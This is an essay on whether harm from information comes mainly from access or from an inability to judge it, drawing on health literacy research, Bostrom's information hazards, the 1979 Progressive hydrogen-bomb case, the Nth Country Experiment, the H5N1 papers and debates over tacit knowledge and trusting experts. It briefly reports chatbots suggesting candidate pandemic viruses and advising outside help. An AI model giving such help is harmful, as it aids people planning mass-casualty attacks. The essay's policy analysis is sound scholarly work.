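# Whether the risk from information lies in access to it or in the ability to evaluate it

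## What access and evaluation mean, and the two kinds of harm at stake

Information can lead to harm in two ways. Someone may obtain knowledge that lets them do damage, such as a method for growing a dangerous virus, or someone may believe wrong information and act on it. The question of which carries more risk became practical when AI systems began to answer detailed questions about medicine and biology for anyone who asks. If the risk comes mostly from access to information, developers and governments can lower it by restricting what the systems give out. Restriction does little if the risk comes mostly from people's inability to judge information, because those people need better judgement or better answers.

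Suppose a woman comes home from a long flight, and two days later her left calf is sore and swollen. She describes it to an AI system, which lists three possible explanations: a strained muscle, a skin infection, and a clot in a deep vein of the leg. The clot is the correct explanation and the one that calls for a doctor the same day, because a piece of it can break off and block an artery in the lung. A strain calls for rest. She has to choose among these explanations without any medical training.

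Four things have to go right before she gets to a hospital. First, she needs *access*, meaning the correct explanation is available to her in a library, through a search or from an AI system. For leg clots, access has been good for decades. Second, she has to get the explanation out of the source by asking the right question and supplying the right facts, which is *elicitation*. If she had left out the flight, the system might have listed only strains and cramps, although a fuller question would have brought up the clot. Third, she has to tell the correct explanation from the incorrect ones, which is *evaluation*. Finally, she has to act. She may conclude that she has a clot and still put off the trip until the weekend because the hospital is an hour away or she doesn't want to make a fuss.

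An observer who knows only that she stayed at home cannot tell which step failed. The possibility of a clot may never have come up, she may have passed over it, or she may have believed it and stayed home anyway. A better AI system might fix the first failure but would not fix the last.

Researchers who study health literacy, or how people find and use information about their health, arrived at much the same division. *Health literacy and public health* (Sørensen, Van den Broucke and colleagues, 2012) collects 17 published definitions of the term and 12 models, and condenses them into four competences: to access, understand, appraise and apply health information. "Access" includes seeking, finding and obtaining information, so it covers elicitation, and "appraise" is close to evaluation.

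The World Health Organization's 1998 definition, one of the older ones in their collection, goes from gaining access to information to understanding and using it, with no step at which a person might decide that the information is wrong. Only three of the 17 definitions use the word "evaluate". Leaving out evaluation makes some sense for a leaflet from a clinic, where someone competent has already removed the wrong answers, but less sense for a list of three explanations of which two are wrong.

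### Judging the content and judging the source

Understanding an explanation is easier than evaluating it. The woman can follow all three explanations and be no closer to knowing which to accept. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010), a paper on how people guard against misinformation, makes the general point that a listener can understand exactly what a speaker means and still reject it. The paper then distinguishes between checking the content of a message (what to believe) and checking its source (who to believe).

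To judge content, people compare a new claim with what they already believe. In one of the paper's examples, a listener thinks that Gil is a doctor and then hears from Lucy that Gil is 22. The listener also knows that medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong about his age or Gil is not a doctor. This check takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already calls up some of the relevant beliefs. But it only works if the listener has those beliefs. A physician who heard about the calf would compare the story with what physicians know about clots, long flights and swelling on one side only. The woman lacks that knowledge, so all three explanations fit with everything she believes.

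People judge a source by whether it is competent and whether it means well, and Sperber and colleagues treat both as necessary. They add that both vary with the topic and the circumstances, so a careful listener would trust the same informant on some matters and not on others. That is hard work, and people often rely on a general impression instead. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) explain that non-experts rely heavily on sources in science because they lack the specialised knowledge to check most claims themselves, and so they ask whom to believe. *Deference* means adopting an answer because the source gave it.

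Deference can settle whether the woman should consult the AI system. If the system gives her three explanations and ranks them, she can also defer to the ranking, and the outcome then depends on how good the ranking is. If it doesn't rank them, she has to judge their content herself, however much she trusts the system, because all three come from the same source.

### True information and false advice

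The best-known term in this area is "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The paper sorts these hazards into a long list of types. It sets aside harm from false information, partly because many of the ways such information does damage are obvious. For example, people suffer if they wrongly believe that a carcinogenic medicine is safe or that a safe one causes cancer.

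Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer for readers who knew the term but hadn't read the paper, also limits the term to true information. It corrects the common misreading that an information hazard harms only the person who learns the information. Some hazards do work that way, as when a spoiler ruins a film, but the ones that worry people most harm others.

By this definition, an AI system creates an information hazard if it gives correct instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, but not if it falsely assures the woman that her calf is only strained. An inquiry limited to Bostrom's term would therefore leave out the second case, and bad advice is not rare. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team rated 888 chatbot answers and found between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot.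 Newer models have since replaced all four chatbots tested.

Another reason to consider false information is that if all the information were true, there would be almost nothing to evaluate, and the risk would lie in access by definition.

True information can still lead people wrong. Bostrom gives the example of Bob, who believes that a certain scripture is literally true and does whatever it commands, but does not know that it commands him to drink sea water. Anyone who shows him the line gives him true information about what the book contains, which leads to harm because of his false belief about the scripture. Bostrom puts harm from incomplete knowledge in the same category. The woman's list of possible causes for a swollen calf is a similar case. Strains, infections and clots can all make a calf swell, so every item on the list may be true, but she still comes to harm if she picks the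 wrong one. Bostrom suggests that the best response to some hazards of this sort may be to provide more information.

AI researchers have not used the term "information hazard" consistently. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas and reserves "information hazards" for systems that leak or correctly infer private or other sensitive information. It puts bad medical advice under "misinformation harms" and help with code for weapon systems under "malicious uses", although working code of that kind is clearly an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

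### Harm to the user and misuse

*Harm to the user* is harm that a well-meaning person causes to themselves, or to someone in their care, by acting on information. The woman with the swollen calf faces this risk. *Misuse* is deliberate harm that someone does to others with the help of information, such as releasing a pathogen after asking an AI system how to culture it.

Safety work on AI usually treats the two kinds of harm separately. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a short account of an expert review of the evidence, gives facilitating cyberattacks as its example of malicious use and misleading information as its example of malfunction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from mistakes by whether there is an adversary. Mistakes involve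 no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically. The paper therefore rates severe harm as much less likely from AI mistakes than from misuse, and it focuses on misuse and on AI systems whose aims differ from their developers'. To address misuse, the company tests whether a model can cause harm and, if it can, adds security measures and limits on deployment.

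That ordering concerns severe harm. Bad advice to patients harms them one at a time, and the total harm could be large even if no catastrophe ever occurred.

The woman suffers if she cannot tell the right explanation from the wrong ones, but other people are safer if the would-be attacker cannot tell a working protocol from a broken one. A reader's comment beneath the explainer from Convergence Analysis asks how people who are not nuclear specialists would tell that a bomb design is flawed. Probably most of them couldn't, and a flawed design in their hands is less of a threat than a sound one, though a botched attempt can still hurt people. But anything that helps non-experts in general to recognise correct answers, whether schooling, clearer writing or an AI system that flags its own errors, may help both the patient and the attacker.

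### A two-factor model

Some simple arithmetic shows how access and evaluation combine. The chance that a person acts on a correct answer equals the chance that the correct answer appears in front of them, multiplied by the chance that they pick it once it is there:

P(acts on the correct answer) = P(the answer appears) × P(picks it, given that it appears)

Access and elicitation together determine the first factor, and evaluation determines the second.

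Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI system includes the correct explanation for 90% of people like the woman, and that 40% of those who see it pick it. Then 36% of them (0.9 × 0.4) do the right thing. Picking correctly 40% of the time is barely better than guessing, since someone who chose at random from a list of three would be right a third of the time.

If the system never left the correct explanation out, the result would be 1 × 0.4 = 0.40, which helps four more people in every hundred. Raising the second factor by the same tenth, from 0.4 to 0.5, gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and helps nine more. The gain from improving one factor is proportional to the other, so a given improvement does the most good when it goes to the smaller factor. The product can also never exceed the smaller factor. Where people seldom come across the correct answer but nearly always recognise it, they need better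 access.

For misuse, the aim is to lower the product, and restriction is more effective at this than the example suggests. Halving either factor halves the product. If a developer keeps the correct answer out of half the replies in which it would have appeared, the product falls from 0.36 to 0.18, even though the people asking were already poor judges.

Improving one factor can also worsen another. A system that lists ten explanations will leave out the correct one less often than a system that lists three, but it will make the choice harder. If it includes the correct explanation 99 times in 100 but people then pick it only one time in five, the chance that they end up with it drops to about 0.20. A system that gives only one explanation has the opposite effect. People who defer to it accept the answer almost automatically, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the answer is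 right.

The model is also crude because it ignores people who would have found the answer unaided, and it doesn't count the harm of picking a wrong one, which for a patient can be worse than having no answer. It also treats picking an answer as acting on it. That is roughly fair for a trip to the hospital but not for laboratory work, because carrying out even a correct protocol can take *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey.

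### Where the risk might lie

On the access view, the danger depends on what information people can obtain, so the way to reduce it is to control access. On the evaluation view, people can already obtain much of the information, and the danger depends on whether they can tell which parts are correct. On the trust view, non-experts can rarely judge the content of a technical claim, so the danger depends on whether the sources they defer to are trustworthy. *Who Speaks for Science?*, an article on science education, takes the trust view without much qualification. It argues that members of the public should assess the credibility of whoever claims to speak for science and should not try to weigh the evidence themselves.

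## The view that the risk lies in access

The access view starts from the fact that most would-be attackers don't know how to make a weapon that kills thousands. If someone publishes correct instructions, a few of them may then be able to make one, even though nothing else about them has changed.

Publication is also permanent, whereas an editor who holds back an article can still print it later. Warren (1979) gave this point great weight in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, a federal court ruling that stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Legislators can repeal a bad law and a higher court can correct a judge's error, but no one can correct a mistake that kills people. The judge called this difference the "disparity of risk".

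Withholding information from everyone also means that nobody has to work out who is dangerous. Suppose that one person in ten million would use a set of instructions to kill. An AI system with 500 million users would have about 50 such people among them, and the developer could not identify them from their questions, because a student and a poisoner may type the same words.

The argument is strongest where hardly anyone else needs the information. Warren could see no plausible reason why citizens needed technical details of the hydrogen bomb in order to debate nuclear policy. In rough terms, withholding is worthwhile when

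p × H > B

where p is the probability that publication leads to a disaster that would not otherwise happen, H is the harm the disaster would do, and B is the benefit that readers lose. If H is millions of lives, p can be tiny and the inequality still holds. But then anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can justify withholding almost anything. Much of the dispute about access is therefore a dispute about p, or how much difference the information makes to someone who gets hold of it.

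### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom's typology separates several ways true information can raise p. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom points out that a well-prepared developer may need only the idea, and that just learning that something can be done sometimes helps.

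An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for one that works, and a warning about the most worrying method shortens the search. As defenders get better at focusing on their own worst weaknesses, their conclusions therefore become more useful to an enemy.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. The relevant type is *enemy hazard*, in which an enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information. His main example is military research. A country pays to develop a new weapon, the design reaches other countries through spies or leaks, and the country's soldiers face that weapon in the next war. One precaution that requires no secrecy is to do less of this research.

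These hazards call for different precautions. An editor can cut the data from a paper and still leave the idea in it. The only remedy for an attention hazard is silence, and a clumsy attempt to impose it can make things worse, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

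Bostrom is not a straightforward advocate of restriction, though people often cite him in support of it. He argues for caution because harms from true information are common, sometimes enormous and easy to overlook. But he also writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He warns that restrictive policies have often served special interests. At the end he sets out two attitudes, one more selective about which knowledge to promote and one loyal to free inquiry despite its costs, and he doesn't choose between them. He suggests that the best reason for loyalty to free inquiry may itself be an information hazard, which he calls *norm hazard*. Convenient exceptions to truthfulness may wear away a norm that is hard to replace.

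### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, asked the US Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of a draft article in which Howard Morland, a freelance writer, tried to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The department asked the magazine to remove parts of the article, the magazine refused, and the government sued. On 26 March Judge Warren ordered the magazine not to publish those parts while the case went on. As far as the judge knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

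The magazine's main defence was that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. One statement printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive* predicted that independent experts might well agree, because many competent scientists could work out the information from public documents. The government replied that some of the ideas had never appeared in print and that the danger lay in bringing them together. Hans Bethe, an eminent physicist, gave evidence for the government.

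Warren sided with Bethe, but also considered what would follow if more of the material were public. Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise the relevant facts, and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. The judge compared him to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the people who could buy the magazine could have done that calculation.

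The court also found that public sources suggested several possible designs, none of which correctly described the one the United States used. A reader of those sources was therefore in much the same position as the woman with the swollen calf and her three explanations. With the article, readers would not have had to choose among the designs themselves, so by restricting access to it, Warren protected the work of sorting the facts as well as the facts themselves.

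He feared that the article would help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, by giving it what he called "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He didn't believe that it would let anyone build one in a basement, since a bomb takes a large industry and a staff of resourceful scientists. Even good scientists can be stuck in a blind alley for a long time. In the late 1930s, he recalled, a French team left an elementary-looking step out of its account of the nuclear chain reaction, and no physicist noticed for about a year.

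The order eventually failed. Other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article came out in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The sociologist MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, thinks the lawsuit backfired because it drew attention to the article and, in effect, officially confirmed some of Morland's inferences. Before the lawsuit, a reader without secret knowledge had no good way to tell whether Morland had guessed right.

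There is little sign that the article did the damage the judge feared. Warren counted five countries with a hydrogen bomb in 1979, and MacKenzie's chronology, published 17 years later, still lists only five that had tested one. This is weak evidence, because treaties, expense and the difficulty of making nuclear material also hold countries back, and a secret programme might not show up in the count. But it suggests that the lack of an explanation was not the main thing stopping other countries.

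### The Nth Country Experiment

Fifteen years earlier, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had tested the access view more directly. By 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and officials worried about the "Nth country" that would get them next. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb from unclassified sources alone, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has collected the surviving paperwork.

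Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and a third later replaced one of them. They could use any open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid all contact with classified material. The managers required them to communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, fearing that real weapons designers would reveal information through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

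The managers had planned for the work to take one year, but it took about three. Nobody built the bomb, and the physicists did not find out whether it would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of roughly the same order as Hiroshima.

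The experiment counts against the simplest version of the access view. The United States had kept its designs secret for two decades, yet three young people produced a workable design. An Nth country would still have lacked the nuclear material, which the National Security Archive considers the most significant barrier even today.

But the three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and when an official asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they couldn't. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which its inventors had not known. In Bostrom's terms, the idea had become public in 1945, and people with enough training could supply the data themselves. The experiment provides little evidence of what someone without that training could do with the same library.

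When the Department of Energy later released the reports, its reviewers removed both the design and the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. They evidently thought that a reading list could be dangerous even though each work on it was public.

### The bird flu papers

The third case concerns H5N1, a bird flu virus. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that more than half of the few people known to have caught it had died, but that it didn't pass from person to person. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

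The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises on biological research open to misuse, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over the journals. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full and asked for the removal of the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that it did not think the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds justified the risk of misuse.

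Here B was much harder to dismiss than in the hydrogen bomb case. Scientists who monitor bird flu might want to know which mutations to look for, but an attacker might want the same details. The board therefore did not want to withhold them from people with what *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* calls "a legitimate need to know". But selective sharing loses one advantage of withholding information from everybody, which is that officials don't have to work out who is dangerous. They instead have to identify many trustworthy people, in this case across dozens of countries.

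The idea was also already public. Fouchier had described the result at a conference in Malta in September, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes, and had called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Cutting the methods from the papers would have reduced the data hazard, but people already knew that the experiment had worked, and months of headlines spread the news to far more.

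In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* At the end of March, the White House issued a new policy on this kind of research, which Holtcamp (2012) describes in *One Study, Two Paths*. That same week, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, and by the end of June both journals had published them in full.

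This case is the least informative of the three as a test of the access view, because nobody tried to find out whether an outsider could repeat the work from the full papers or from the censored ones. It does show how little evidence the experts had. The board reversed itself within about four months, partly because the manuscripts had been revised, but nobody had measured how much the details would help an attacker.

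### "The information is already public"

AI systems learn largely from published text, so critics of the access view often argue that there is nothing to protect. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing about biological weapons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concede that chatbots may make dangerous knowledge easier for non-experts to reach, but add that much, perhaps all, of this information is available to anyone better than average at searching the internet. If they are right, a user whom a chatbot refuses can turn to a search engine instead.

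Defenders of the access view reply that public information still takes effort to find and assemble. In 2023, OpenAI listed as a key risk of its model GPT-4 the ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" in a form that non-experts could understand, and to shorten the time users spend on research. Lentzos and colleagues also describe an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the same year, in which students used chatbots to look into how someone might obtain a dangerous virus. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate viruses and advised anyone who lacked the skills to bring in outside help. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure how much time the chatbots saved.

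Suppose that the public literature contains 12 plausible methods, only one of which works, and that each takes three months to try. Someone who tries them in random order will need 6.5 attempts on average, or 19.5 months. An adviser who names the right method at the start cuts that to three months using only public information. Many people would give up long before finding it on their own, so for them the adviser makes the difference between failing and succeeding.

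The reply is partly convincing, and it fits how both Judge Warren and the reviewers who censored the reading list behaved. But it depends on the adviser being good. An adviser who confidently names the wrong method wastes three months and may put the user off the right one. The reply also stretches the meaning of "access". An adviser who says which of 12 public methods works has evaluated the methods for the user, and a person who could have recognised the right one unaided would have gained much less.

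A weaker version of the objection still holds. Restricting public information mostly delays well-trained people rather than stopping them. Warren thought the delay was worthwhile in the case of hydrogen bombs, and it may be, but delay is a smaller benefit than prevention and has to be weighed against what other readers lose.

### What instructions leave out

A second objection is that even if an attacker got perfect instructions, they would not be enough. Frank made this point himself when he introduced the Nth Country briefings. He said that after the war, many people had believed the atomic bomb had a secret that a spy could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would expect the understanding behind them to be much harder to transfer.

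MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi turned this into a general argument in a 1995 paper, reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argue that explicit knowledge spreads through documents, whereas people have to pass on tacit knowledge in person or rediscover it by practice. If designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, a country with every relevant document might still be unable to build them, and the skill could die out if nobody practised it for a couple of generations.

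Their first evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner, a physicist who later won a Nobel prize, advised a friend not to join, saying the bomb would be easy to put together once the nuclear material was ready. The first plan allowed for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had barely considered.

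MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said that even the best computer models only approximated what happens in an explosion, and that experienced people had to judge when to trust the models. By one estimate, a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but found it impossible.

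The most striking evidence comes from attempts to copy the atomic bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet team had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but still took four years to produce a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the original. Its scientists had to redo the calculations and the experiments. Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos, but took five years and ended up with a different design. Iraq searched the literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment abroad, but had no bomb by 1991 after some 15 years of trying. A shortage of skilled people and an Israeli air raid on its reactor held it back.

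These histories are weaker evidence than they seem. All three countries also had to produce the nuclear material, which is slow and expensive, so the years they took do not show how difficult the design was. Many of the American designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive for stressing their own judgement. The first tests of the later nuclear powers all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong form of their thesis. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also allow that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

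The argument may be stronger in biology, because living material is less predictable. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past state programmes and found that even information and expertise together did not guarantee success. Much depended on how managers organised the work. Secrecy made success harder because it limited the sharing of knowledge among the people who needed it.

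The clearest example is a Soviet case that Ouagrham-Gormley describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant's trained staff could not make the weapon from them. Production took five years to achieve, and the gaps in knowledge closed only after scientists from the original institute came to work alongside the staff. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, people and surroundings took three further years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of the missing knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member, so it tends to disappear when the team splits up.

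Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, finds the same problem even in routine laboratory work. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can move small amounts of liquid properly. Olvera also gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but harmed nobody when it sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a rooftop.

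A reader with laboratory experience commented beneath the essay that this was exaggerated. The reader wrote that introductory chemistry courses teach several of the supposedly tacit skills and that Aum was freakishly incompetent, and pointed instead to the Rajneeshee cult, whose less dramatic attack succeeded in 1984. The cult poisoned salad bars with salmonella, an attack that Lentzos and colleagues regard as basic. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a high barrier to weapons that could kill on a huge scale but a low one to cruder attacks.

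### Practice, feedback and advice

However, people do acquire tacit knowledge, mainly through trial and error. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all eventually learned enough to build nuclear weapons. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process without necessarily stopping it.

A beginner whose culture dies learns that something went wrong but not what. An experienced colleague can often identify the problem, and defenders of the access view expect an AI system to provide some of the same help. The visiting scientists at Stepnogorsk provided it in person. Livermore's managers took such help seriously enough to keep even a raised eyebrow from their three physicists. An AI system that replies "that won't work" gives the same kind of feedback, and a user can ask for it at any hour.

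Ouagrham-Gormley answers that people without knowledge of the field cannot tell whether the system's diagnosis is correct. Experiments have found critical errors in AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice that a non-expert would miss. Even flawless advice is only explicit knowledge, so it can't give anyone manual skill.

The first half of that answer weakens as AI systems make fewer errors. Someone who can't judge advice can also sometimes get round the problem by following it and seeing what happens. This works better when mistakes show quickly. A dead culture is obvious within days, whereas Aum's specialists apparently learned that their preparation was useless only after they had used it.

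The second half is harder to overcome. A colleague at the next bench notices things that a beginner would not think to mention, such as an awkward grip or a draught from the window. An AI system that works from the beginner's typed description may fail to elicit these details, even if it could identify the problem once told. Olvera thinks that video feedback could narrow this gap and that laboratory robots may one day take over much of the skilled work, though at present experts must calibrate them for each new task.

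### What evidence would decide

Researchers could test both replies with one experiment in which three groups of beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task. The first group would have only the internet. The second would also have a folder of the correct published instructions, chosen by an expert. The third would have both, plus an AI adviser to whom they could describe each failure.

If the people with the folder did much better than those with only the internet, finding and sorting public information would be a real obstacle, and the "already public" objection would be much weaker. If the adviser improved results further, it would be making up for some of the missing tacit knowledge. If all three groups got stuck at the same step of the practical work, the obstacle would be manual skill, and withholding the instructions would have achieved very little.

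The experiment would have to last for months, since the reply about feedback depends on people failing repeatedly and learning from it. A written test would not be enough. Olvera complains that most evaluations of AI systems in biology measure textbook knowledge, the part nobody disputes. It would also help to include people with different amounts of training, because the Livermore physicists show how far a good education can take someone with only public sources.

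Trials in biology have begun to make some of these comparisons. Ouagrham-Gormley would still warn against reading too much into success at a single stage, because a cultured pathogen is not yet a weapon and each later stage takes different skills. No one could ethically test the whole process, so any estimate of p will continue to depend partly on a few historical cases.

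## The view that the risk lies in evaluation

In Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Critias has been defending the idea of a "science of science", or knowledge of knowledge itself. Whoever had it would recognise what they and other people knew and did not know. Socrates sees the appeal, because people would then attempt only what they understood and leave the rest to those who understood it, so households and cities would run without error.

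Socrates then applies the idea to medicine. A doctor knows about health and disease, so anyone testing a doctor has to ask about those subjects and judge whether what the doctor says is true and the treatment is right. Only another doctor can do that. Someone who knows what knowledge is but doesn't know medicine could tell at most that the doctor knows something, but not what. Socrates concludes that people can recognise only practitioners of their own craft.

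If he is right, the woman with the swollen calf is in trouble even if every medical textbook is free and every AI system answers her questions. She would need medical knowledge to choose among the three explanations, or to judge anyone who offered to choose for her. On the evaluation view, the danger lies in her inability to make these judgments.

### Hardwig on relying on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, shares much of this pessimism but thinks that people should defer to experts anyway. He starts by noting how few of his own beliefs he could defend. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, but he has the evidence for neither, and life is too short to collect the evidence for everything he believes. He suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to understand the evidence for some beliefs, such as the theory of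 relativity.

A layperson can still have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. Hardwig considers this a rational basis for believing the claim, but an odd one, because it is not evidence for the claim itself. In his view, the case against smoking is no stronger after a layperson learns that a researcher has studied the matter. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this and argues that laypeople who rely on testimony do have evidence. Both sides accept that whether a patient's belief is rational depends on how good her reasons are for thinking that the expert knows, and this matters more to her than the disagreement.

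Hardwig doubts that a layperson can do much to test experts. With the right questions she might catch a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". If she suspects that her doctor is incompetent, she would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. She can ask other doctors, but then she is relying on them. He does allow her to reject an expert who is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Otherwise he thinks she should not diagnose herself, with or without reading up on her symptoms first, since even a second-rate expert will have a better opinion than hers.

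Experts are in the same position with most of the information they use. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. But physicists can test one another's arguments, so they are likely to detect a colleague's bias or dishonesty. A layperson cannot test those arguments, so an expert's motives matter more to her than to the expert's peers.

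Hardwig's advice stops helping when experts disagree. He says that a layperson who cannot rank them must either suspend belief or choose on some basis that isn't rational. The woman cannot suspend belief for long, because staying at home while she makes up her mind is what she would do if she had decided she had a strained muscle.

### Goldman's problem of two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the case that Hardwig leaves open. He objects to the word "blind", which Hardwig used in a later paper to describe a layperson's trust in an expert. In one of his examples, a driver rests in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it after looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded, which is evidence about the source rather than the cars.

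Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Knowing more than most people is not enough, because most people may know almost nothing about the subject. Being an expert is also different from having a reputation as one.

Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, objects that a definition in terms of true beliefs counts some non-experts as experts. He imagines Max, who knows no mathematics but can get an answer at any time from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are nearly always right, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore requires an expert to possess the evidence and to reason well from it. But for someone who only wants a correct answer, Max is as good a source as his friend, as long as the friend keeps answering him.

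Goldman's problem is how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. Suppose that the woman rings a pharmacist, who says she has strained a muscle, and then a nurse, who says she may have a clot. If she were a doctor, she could compare each answer with her own opinion. She has no opinion that she trusts, so she needs evidence about the pharmacist and the nurse. Goldman lists five kinds:

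- the arguments that the two experts give for their own view and against the other's
- the agreement of further experts with one of them
- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who are in a position to rate experts, including the qualifications that they award
- signs of interests or biases
- the experts' track records.

None of this helps her to choose among three explanations from a single AI system. She has to find a second source first.

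### Arguments between experts

If the pharmacist and the nurse argue in front of her, she can follow some of what they say. Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if a novice can find out whether it is true, and *esoteric* if only experts can. The statement that she lifted a heavy suitcase the day before is exoteric. Statements about how often clots follow long flights, or how strongly a swelling on one side points to a clot, are esoteric. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so she can seldom check the reasoning for a conclusion before accepting it.

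Goldman thinks the woman can still learn something from how the argument goes. Suppose the nurse has a reply to every point the pharmacist makes, but the pharmacist never answers the point about the flight. The woman cannot tell whether the nurse's replies are correct, but the nurse may have more replies because she knows more, which would make her more likely to be right. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers may also show that someone has thought about the objections before, though he considers this a much weaker sign.

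In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that an orator will be more convincing than a doctor, even about health, to a crowd of people who do not know the subject. Those who do know it would find the doctor more convincing. Skill in persuasion therefore misleads the people who most need guidance. Grundmann gives skill in debate almost no weight as evidence of expertise, because a quack may answer objections as well as a competent expert or better. He adds that a novice could improve the test by counting only good objections and correct replies, but would have to be an expert to identify them.

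Goldman and Grundmann are partly disagreeing about a quantity, namely how much more often good advisers than poor ones argue well.

### What a sign of competence is worth

Suppose that 80% of good advisers answer objections smoothly and that 50% of poor ones do too. The woman has no idea whether hers is good or poor, so she starts from even odds. Out of 200 advisers, 100 good and 100 poor, 80 good ones and 50 poor ones will show the sign. If hers shows it, the chance that the adviser is good is

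80 / (80 + 50) = 0.62

so the sign has moved her from 50% to about 62%. That is some help, but she would still be wrong about the adviser nearly four times in ten.

She learns more when the sign is missing. Twenty of the good advisers and 50 of the poor ones stumble over objections, so an adviser who stumbles has a 29% chance of being good. This fits Hardwig's remark that laypeople can catch the more obvious quacks. It is easier to rule out an adviser who fails a simple test than to be confident in one who passes.

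The result also depends on her initial estimate. If one adviser in ten is good, the sign raises that estimate from 10% to just 15%. On a website full of invented cures, a smooth answer should do little to reassure her.

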